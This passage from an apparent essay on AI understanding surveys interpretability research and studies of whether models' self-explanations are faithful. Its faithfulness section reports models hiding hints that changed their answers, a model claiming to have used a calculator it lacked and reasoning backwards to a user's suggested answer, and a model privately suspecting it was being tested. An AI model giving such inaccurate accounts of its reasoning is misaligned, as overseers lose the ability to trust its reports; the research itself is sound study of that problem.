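Chacón Sartori concludes that correct actions and explanations aren't enough for understanding, and that the system must also act because of its explanation, a connection philosophers call the basing relation. The success rates don't measure this connection, since a model could score 100 percent on both while choosing every change out of habit and adding the right explanation separately. When Chacón Sartori used versions of the models that reason for longer, mismatches between action and explanation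 fell from 50 to 20 percent, but the programs didn't run any faster. A more direct test of the connection would give the model a false reading for cache misses and check whether it changes its choice as well as its explanation.

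## What happens inside a model when it handles a concept?

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason, so some researchers study what the network computes as well as what it writes. In this field, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers can record every number in a network, change any of them and run the network again, which gives them a great advantage over brain scientists. The hard part is working out what the numbers mean. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

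Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use such research to defend a model-based account of understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and look for three kinds. Conceptual understanding connects the many descriptions of one thing, state-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts, and principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. A model might have conceptual understanding of a subject but lack principled understanding of it.

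### Finding a feature

When a model processes a token, each layer produces a vector of activations. A single number in this vector is rarely meaningful, because it rises and falls with many unrelated topics. Researchers have had more success interpreting features, which are directions in the space of these vectors. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stood for bridges. The vector (3, 4) would score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, indicating that the text strongly involves a bridge. The vector (4, −3) is just as long, but it would score 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.

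A layer can hold many more features than it has numbers if the features' directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, since activity along one direction also registers faintly along others. The interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together, as with the Eiffel Tower and quantum physics.

To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation vector from a large dictionary of directions:

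*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where *x* is the activation vector, *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a direction and each *f*, which can't be negative, is the strength of that feature. Training penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector and also penalizes the strengths themselves, so most of them end up at zero. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. The researchers name a feature afterwards, by reading the passages in which it is strongest.

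Templeton, Conerly and colleagues did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic then offered to the public. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, though about 65 percent of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at once, and these accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations.

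### The Golden Gate Bridge

One feature was most active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also the most active feature, on average, in the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well about 1,000 activations matched the feature's description. All the strong activations matched, while some weaker ones were responses to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

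So far this is only a correlation. To find out whether the feature affected what Claude wrote, the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, without retraining the model or adding any instruction to its prompt. Claude usually said it had no physical form when asked, but now it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the altered model, which the public could use for 24 hours, recommended spending $10 on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

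Another feature seems to track mistakes in computer code. It was active when a Python program contained the misspelled variable "rihgt", and when programs in two other languages contained the same misspelling, but not when "rihgt" appeared in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero, which involves no misspelling. When Templeton and colleagues increased the feature's activity on a correct program, Claude wrote an error message for a mistake that wasn't there. When they made its activity negative on a faulty program, Claude gave the output the program would have produced without the mistake.

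### Is the feature about the bridge?

A feature's name can fit only its strong activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the study, points out that most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Steering a feature at ten times its normal maximum is also limited as evidence, because it shows more about what the feature can do under extreme conditions than about what it does in normal use.

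The philosophical objection is that a feature can correlate with a thing without being about it. Beckmann and Queloz accept that any network that predicts text well must contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, so they add two requirements for a feature to be about the bridge. First, the feature must help cause the model's behavior concerning the bridge, in a way that explains why the model does well. Steering supports the causal part. Second, it must be possible for the feature to be wrong. They cite an argument by the philosophers Mollo and Millière that training keeps internal states because of what they track, much as evolution kept hearts because they pump blood. If the feature's function is to track this bridge, then activating for a different bridge can count as an error.

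This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that features have no effect on a model's behavior. It won't persuade a follower of Searle, who would say that a feature can have a causal function and still mean nothing to the model. Researchers also have to test each feature separately. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report the preliminary result that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behavior. A feature can therefore respond reliably to something and still have little influence on the output.

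### A board the model never saw

Representing a fact requires connections between features. In the simplest case, strong activity along the Golden Gate Bridge direction makes a later step in the network add activity along a direction for San Francisco. Training fixes this connection permanently, but many facts change. The best evidence that a model can track such changes comes from the board game Othello.

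In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A list of past moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds each square now. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had withheld from training. A quarter of all possible games begin with that opening.

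To test whether the network represented the board, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's activations. Simple linear probes, which use one direction per property, were poor at identifying black and white discs. More complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7 percent. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves, because the same calculation then works for either player.

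A probe can find information that the network never uses, so both teams also changed the activations. For example, they altered the representation of a disc's color without changing the list of moves. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

Near the end of a game, the network seems to rely less on the board and more on simple rules. Other researchers found "clock neurons" that track how far the game has progressed and raise the probability of moves that are common late in a game, such as those on edge squares.

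In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained Othello models to write out the full board. When a model's board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The models seemed to recover just enough of the board to choose the next move. This is consistent with the experiments with altered discs, which showed that a network uses its representation of the board for the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues tested whether that representation carries over to new tasks, and often it didn't.

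### A network that stopped memorizing

The clearest case of a learned rule comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network on sums in which the numbers start again at 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. They trained it on only some of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all the training examples right and nearly all the others wrong, as we would expect if it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

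The researchers worked out what the network had learned by examining its internal numbers and disabling parts of it. The network treats each number as a rotation. On a clock with 12 hours, 9 + 5 gives 2. Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. The network represents a turn by its cosine and sine, which makes 9 the pair (0, −1) and 5 the pair (−0.87, 0.5). It then combines the pairs using two rules from school trigonometry:

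cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

The first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The pair (0.5, 0.87) represents a turn of 60 degrees, which is 2 on the clock. The calculation never produces 14, because a turn of 420 degrees ends in the same place as a turn of 60.

The network still has to choose an answer. It scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the result. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore does the same calculation on other circles that turn faster, and adds up the scores. On a circle that turns three times as fast, each hour is 90 degrees:

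| Candidate answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The fast circle alone can't separate 2 from 6 and 10, and the slow one barely separates 2 from 1 and 3. With both circles combined, 2 scores well above the other numbers. The real network used five speeds.

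The researchers also tracked the change by disabling either the rotation mechanism or everything else at various points during training, then measuring how well the remaining part performed. The mechanism had developed gradually while the network was still getting new sums wrong. Accuracy on those sums jumped only when the memorized answers faded. They faded because training also penalized large internal numbers, and one compact rule incurs a smaller penalty than thousands of stored answers. Without that penalty, the network didn't switch from memorized answers to the rule.

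The network began as something like LOOK-UP and ended as something like EQUATION. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the network meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it unifies many facts under a true principle and can apply that principle to new cases. But its grasp is very narrow. It can't add on a clock of any other size without further training, and it can't explain why 55 + 71 gives 13. By contrast, most language models can explain almost anything, but we don't know which rules they have.

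### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict extremely well without learning the rule. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million internal numbers on ten million simulated solar systems, showing it only the positions of the planets and their sun. On new systems, its predictions scored above 0.9999 on R², a measure on which 1 is perfect. The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation,

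*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A network that already used this law to predict orbits should need only a few examples to learn to report the forces. The researchers gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, trained it briefly and asked for the rest. Its answers were poor.

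They then trained it to report the strength of the force in thousands of systems, and used a search program to find the formula that best fit its answers. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. To check whether the search was at fault, the researchers ran it on answers from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. It recovered Newton's law every time, so the fault lay with the network.

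They also gave three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 450 positions along a planet's path and the force at ten of them. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. All three models can recite Newton's law, so this looks like another potemkin. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and a physics student might not have realized that either. These models are now more than a year old.

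Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the network's failure to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn from the data that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001, and it learned this too poorly to work out distances. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. When their network was given 100 past positions, it predicted the next one by continuing a curve, as Kepler did, and encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost exactly but the force less well. When it was given only the last two, it calculated the force, as Newton did, and encoded that almost exactly.

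The second result is less surprising than it sounds. You can work out from two positions where a planet would go in a straight line, and only the sun's pull is missing, so any network that predicts well from two positions has to compute something close to the force. The suns in this simulation also all had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how mass affects the force. More importantly, the network with the longer memory predicted orbits better. Training for accuracy alone therefore won't lead a network to the force law, and may lead it away from that law. A network that fits ellipses has learned something true about planets, but it can't work out what would happen if the Sun lost half its mass.

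### Many mechanisms at once

Large language models contain what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of deep and shallow mechanisms, and often use both for the same answer. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the probability of every sport, while the name separately raises the probability of basketball and lowers that of the others. Claude also adds two-digit numbers by combining separate mechanisms.

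Researchers found a circuit, or group of connected parts, that correctly handles the logical form of valid arguments such as "all apples are vegetations, and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions." Shallower mechanisms respond to how plausible the statements are and can outweigh this circuit, so models accept this argument less often than an equally valid one about edible fruits. People have the same bias, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding it and at looking for a few principles that cover many cases.

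The two kinds of mechanism are partly separable. Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs each. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about text in its prompt.

A model can also fail to connect facts it has stored. It may have stored who directed a film and where that director was born, and still fail to answer where the film's director was born. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes some of these failures to a mismatch between the layers that represent a fact and the layers that reason with it. For example, if the director's name emerges only in a late layer, the computation may already have passed the layers that could retrieve the birthplace. Writing the name down can help, because the network then processes it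 from the first layer onwards. The text of an explanation can therefore help the model produce the rest of it.

### From small networks to large ones

The modular addition network and Othello-GPT are tiny by current standards. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, and that reasoning and planning in the largest models are much harder to explain.

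Some of the findings do carry over to larger models. Large models also combine several remainders when they add ordinary numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line by rotating a representation of how many characters it has written, which resembles the clock trick. Researchers later found board representations like Othello-GPT's in larger models trained on Othello.

Research on newer models also suggests that their internal representations affect what they do. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 causally influence its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that Claude has a small set of representations that it can reason with and control, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.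 If that is right, we should expect only a small part of a large model's processing to look like reasoning.

Researchers can describe nearly everything the modular addition network does, but their account of Claude 3 Sonnet is far less complete. Anthropic says in its summary of that work that the features it found are a small subset of those the model learned. Finding them all by the same method would take far more computing power than training the model did. The method can also mislead. Beckmann and Queloz cite a study in which Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features even from networks with random internal numbers, which have learned nothing. A feature that seems to make sense is therefore weak evidence until someone has changed it and seen the expected effect.

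### Behind a written explanation

Most of these experiments concern a single fact, move or sum. Templeton and colleagues came closer to studying explanations. They found a feature in Claude that was active on functions that add two numbers, whatever the functions were called. They then gave Claude a short program that multiplies 1 by 2 and asked for its output. Claude normally answered 2 and explained that the function returns the product of its inputs. When the researchers held this feature at five times its maximum activation, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

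The altered explanation was clear and consistent, but it described a different program. One feature changed both the answer and the reason, so at least here the explanation was connected to how the model represented the code. But in the altered version Claude wrote the answer, 3, before the explanation. The explanation may partly have been an attempt to fit that answer, and adding 1 and 2 is the obvious way to get 3. This is also a single example that the researchers chose to publish.

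A model makes a hundred or more predictions to write a paragraph on why ice floats, and different mechanisms may produce different parts of it. The word "dense" might come from a representation of how ice compares with water, or simply from the frequency of "less dense" in sentences about ice. The first is plausible because models have features that work across languages, can track changing facts and sometimes compute with rules, but this evidence doesn't show which mechanism produced the word in a particular paragraph.

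The Othello experiments suggest a way to test whether a model's explanation of floating rests on a representation of density. When the researchers altered one disc in the model's internal representation of the board, the moves it treated as legal changed to match. Similarly, reversing the relative densities of ice and water inside a model should make it write that ice is denser, that it sinks, and that lakes freeze from the bottom up. If the model writes that ice is denser than water but still floats, the two claims come from separate mechanisms, like the orbit network's five laws of gravity.

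## Does a model's account of its own reasoning report what it did?

Researchers who can examine a model's network can compare its explanation of its own reasoning with what it computed, which they can't do for an explanation of ice or the tides. Copying what people have written also helps the model much less here, because hardly anyone has written about how a particular model adds two numbers. A model that repeats what people say about addition will describe how people add.

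A self-explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces a reader. The pupil who had memorized 7 × 8 but described adding seven eights gave a plausible but unfaithful account. Suppose another pupil, asked for 36 + 59, guesses that the answer is around 92, works out that it has to end in 5, answers 95, and describes this method when asked. This account is faithful, though the teacher may well doubt it.

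No account reports everything, so faithfulness also depends on what an account leaves out. In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) propose a definition of a good explanation based on counterfactuals (what would have happened if some fact had been different) and on what the listener already believes. By this standard, a pupil who copied an answer from a neighbor should say so, because the pupil would have written a different answer if the neighbor had, and the teacher doesn't know that.

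### Carrying the one

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the same sum by following how its internal features affect one another. The model used two paths. One added rough sizes, something near 36 and something near 60, to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

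When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method schools teach, and it correctly explains why the sum is 95. The account is partly faithful, since one of the paths did combine the 6 with the 9. But the researchers found no carrying, and Claude left out the estimate.

The researchers also checked that the last-digit feature affects what the model writes. It was active when the model filled in the year of a journal's 36th volume, counting from 1959. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit, since 9 + 9 = 18.

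The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusts the network until it adds correctly, by whatever method works, but the model learns to explain addition from texts by people who carry the one. This evidence comes from one sum by a small and now old model, and the tracing method reveals only part of what a network computes.

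The same model's reasoning was sometimes faithful. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it was taking the root and did so. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't compute, it claimed to have used a calculator that it didn't have. In another version of the cosine problem, the user said they had got 4 as the answer. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude changed its steps to reach the new one. Suggesting an answer to the square-root problem didn't change Claude's final answer.

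### Hints that go unmentioned

Tracing a single answer takes a lot of work, so most studies use a simpler method. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful reasoning trace should mention the hint.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). The models' reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so they weren't omitting the hint for lack of space. When the researchers trained models in settings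 that rewarded using a hint, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them in less than 2 percent of cases.

Those rates are now out of date, though they were already better than those of earlier models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models that don't write a trace by default.

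Young repeated the experiment on 12 newer and older models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The measure is

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Hints with added text changed 10,276 of the models' answers, and the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest, 89.9 percent. Model size made little difference. QwQ and OLMo 3.1 Think, which each have 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 percent.

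We can't conclude that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study and 39 percent in Anthropic's, but Young used more explicit hints and judged the responses differently, and the developer may have updated the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) also finds that the way a cue reaches the model affects the result.

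Deciding whether a trace "acknowledges" a hint is also a problem. Young mainly used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second classifier first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the traces without them to a panel of three models.

| The hint | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the second classifier |
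|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two classifiers differ most on the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but Sonnet classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A trace might note what the professor thinks and then argue for the same answer from chemistry. Whether such a trace is faithful depends on whether the model would have chosen that answer from the chemistry alone. It probably wouldn't have, since it gave a different answer without the hint. Nobody graded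 the traces by hand, so we don't know which classifier was more accurate.

Some traces may also be right to omit the hint, because it didn't affect the answer. Young tried a sixth hint that added no text and only moved the target answer to the top of the list. It changed 186 of 5,976 answers to the target, or about 3 percent. If a model would switch that often for no particular reason, up to 186 of the 650 switches in the first row had nothing to do with the hint. Excluding all 186 would raise the rate in that row from 35.5 to about 50 percent. The correction would matter much less for the hints that changed thousands of answers, and it can't explain why so many traces leave out the professor's influence.

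A rough keyword search found that about 87.5 percent of traces mentioned the hints, but only 28.6 percent of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young suggests that models recognize the hints' influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a letter followed by a sentence or two leaves little room to mention a hint. Showing suppression would require asking each model directly why it chose its answer.

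All these experiments test whether a trace mentions one conspicuous influence, not whether the rest of the trace is accurate. Another method, which Young credits to Lanham and colleagues, is to cut a trace short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. The answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others, which makes sense because a model doesn't need the trace when it can answer immediately.

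### What never reaches the page

A reasoning trace omits any computation that the model doesn't write down, and models may soon do more of this unwritten computation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra was to use "recurrent depth", which allows some reasoning to take place outside the usual sequence of steps. Networks of this kind typically run some of their layers several times before writing the next token.

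One response is to translate the internal activity directly into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model to do this. One copy learns to describe a vector of the original model's activations in writing, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards both for rebuilding it accurately, so the description has to carry information about the vector.

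The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which Claude appeared to believe it was being tested but never wrote this. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a description could be wrong about a detail and still help rebuild the vector. The researchers therefore checked these findings with other methods.

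### Are they explanations at all?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own output isn't an explanation in the first place. Sarkar's reasoning goes like this:

1. An explanation of how a model produced an output has to draw on the process that produced it, such as the activations involved.
2. When a user asks for an explanation, the model simply runs again and predicts more text.
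3. This second run has no access to the process behind the first output.
4. So the new text can't reflect that process, accurately or otherwise.

Sarkar calls a model's explanations of its own answers "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. On this view, asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, because the explanation is still only predicted text.

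Sarkar's main example of the danger is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases invented by ChatGPT. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and its answer was yes. The example is a good warning, but it doesn't concern self-explanation, because whether a case exists is a fact about the courts, and a model that could report its own workings perfectly could still get that fact wrong.

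The weak step in the argument is the third. When a language model writes a later token, it draws on the vectors its layers computed for earlier tokens, as well as the words themselves. These include the vectors that produced the answer, so information about how Claude arrived at 95 may be available to it while it explains. But ordinary training does little to encourage a model to use this information, because it rewards explanations that resemble human ones or that people approve of. Sarkar's conclusion may well describe what models usually do, but it doesn't rule out a model using this information in its explanation.

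The first premise is also too strict if it requires an account to mention activations. Claude could have described its method faithfully without mentioning them, by saying "I estimated the size and worked out the last digit separately." Sarkar acknowledges that people hardly ever mention neurons when they explain their behavior, and thinks models' accounts can still be useful for prompting users to question an answer.

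An older experiment seems at first to refute Sarkar. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT whether film reviews were positive and how much each word had contributed to its judgment. For a review that praised a "rare combination of entertainment and education", ChatGPT gave "entertainment" and "education" 0.75 each and "of" zero. They then deleted words ChatGPT had called important and measured how its judgment changed. By such tests, ChatGPT's explanations were about as faithful as those from standard methods, which estimate a word's importance by removing words and observing how the output changes.

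But any English speaker could guess that "entertainment" matters more than "of" in a review. ChatGPT may have scored well because it judges reviews much as people do, so a plausible account also happened to be faithful. To show that a model consults its own states, an experiment has to test it on something an outsider couldn't guess from the text.

### Planting a thought

Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes an experiment on introspection, or awareness of one's own thought processes, that Jack Lindsey at Anthropic devised in 2025. Lindsey added the internal representation of a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The prompt didn't mention bread, so a correct report couldn't have come from the prompt.

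Claude Opus noticed a word injected into its neural activations about one time in five, and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, according to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own neural activations* (2026). That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3 percent, which is still far below the 20 percent detection rate. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also reports that some models could distinguish their own output from words inserted into it by drawing on what they had intended to write. He concludes that current models have some introspective awareness, but calls it "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

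A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its activations contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. Adding accurate information to the prompt about how a model might introspect raised the detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With this information, the model's guesses about which of nine concepts had been injected carried 1.05 bits of information. Perfect guesses would have carried log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the model did much better than chance but was far from reliable.

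Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence than it seems, because injecting the concept of bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" about anything. A model that detects something unusual and then outputs the most likely word will often be right. Experiments on other large open models fit this explanation. The models could detect an injection, but when they named the wrong concept, it was unrelated to the injected one, and their most common wrong answer was "apple".

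Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for a convincing test of introspection. It must require privileged access, so that nobody could pass using only the input. It must also require the model to represent its own state as a state, not just be affected by it. In one type of experiment, models had learned to predict labels based on their own activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. In another type, where researchers inject a change into a model's activations, models couldn't reliably tell that change from an odd change to the prompt. Singh and colleagues think the models detect that something is unusual, but not that it is inside them.

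That would still be a kind of sensitivity to an internal state, much as a dizzy person may not know whether the floor is moving but does notice that something is wrong. A faithful self-explanation requires much more, because noticing a disturbance gives very little information about how the model added two numbers.

Derek Shiller repeated these experiments on a wide range of models, and in *LLM Introspection* (2026) he calls the results of the past year "fairly messy". Other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models. Some models also deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AI, which makes their denials hard to interpret. The models most likely to be able to introspect belong to companies that don't let outsiders run injection experiments on them, so Shiller thinks it is up to those companies' researchers to show that their models are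 different.

### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they do things. In one of their experiments, students who had memorized the word pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when the researchers later asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 percent. When asked why they gave their answers, the students almost never mentioned the words. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

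The words were a planted hint, and the students left them out of their explanations. The test is less precise with people than with models, because researchers can give a model the same question with and without the hint, but they can't make a student forget the words. About half of the students who named the expected brand would have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which ones.

In another experiment, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

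Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who had only heard about an experiment tended to name the same influences as the participants. They concluded that both groups were relying on common beliefs about what causes what. Singh and colleagues' comparison with classifiers follows the same logic. Claude's story about carrying the one has a similar explanation, since anyone would guess that people add that way.

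Lindsey compared models to people when he told Scientific American that "maybe humans don't really know how they do math in their heads either". This is plausible for a sum done at a glance, when reports from both people and models are least reliable. But a person who adds on paper can report each step because the steps are there to look at, and so can a model that writes out its steps and depends on them.

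### A wrong account of a good method

Claude was wrong about how it added 36 and 59, but this doesn't show that it fails to understand addition. Its method, which combines an estimate of the sum with the exact last digit, is sound. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than five, the nearest number with the right last digit is always the sum. A person who used this method on purpose would seem to understand arithmetic rather well.

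The method also works outside explicit addition problems. The last-digit feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had begun at minute 6. Claude predicted that it would end at minute 45. On an ability-based account, this success with a new kind of case counts in Claude's favor. A model-based account depends instead on the mechanism the researchers traced, which is the same however Claude describes it.

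A faithful account wouldn't prove understanding, either. We could program LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, to state which row each answer came from, such as "I found this number in row 2." These reports would always be accurate, but adding them wouldn't improve LOOK-UP's understanding of gravity.

An unfaithful account causes trouble for anyone who uses it to predict what a model can do. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's examiner assumes that a system uses the method it states, and so gives full marks for a whole topic when that method is correct. Carrying the one works for numbers of any length, but a rough estimate of a 30-digit sum will rarely come within five of the answer. An examiner who believed Claude's description that it carries the one would credit it with sums it may not be able to do, and could check only by testing it on some.

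## Can people learn from an explanation whose writer may not understand it?

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a schoolteacher who is a devout creationist and rejects the theory of evolution. The teacher reads up on it anyway to prepare her biology lessons, and correctly tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her. Lackey argues that they now know something their teacher doesn't, because knowing something requires believing it.

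In *On Testimony*, an interview by Richard Marshall, Lackey compares the traditional view, that speakers can only pass on knowledge they have, to a bucket brigade, in which you can't pass on a bucket of water unless you have one. Lackey thinks we learn from people's words and not from their knowledge, so the words only have to be reliable. If that is right, readers could gain knowledge from a model's explanation even if the model knows nothing.

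Defenders of the traditional view can reply that the biologists who wrote the teacher's books did know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, some defenders now require only the first speaker in the chain to have knowledge. On this view, readers can also gain knowledge from a model's paragraph on ice, because the people who first explained why ice floats knew the reason. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) similarly describes models as reliable transmitters of what people have already reasoned out, with no access to the reasons. This view doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody knew to be true until Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. But mathematicians who accept that theorem rely on the proof-checking programs, not on Claude's word.

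Lackey also thinks that a hearer needs some reason to trust the speaker. Suppose you find a diary that an alien has dropped and read in it, in what looks like English, that tigers have eaten some of the inhabitants of the alien's planet. Even if this is true, you shouldn't believe it, because for all you know aliens write their diaries as fiction. Readers have more evidence about whether to trust a model, such as how often it has been right about similar questions.

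### Does understanding pass from one person to another?

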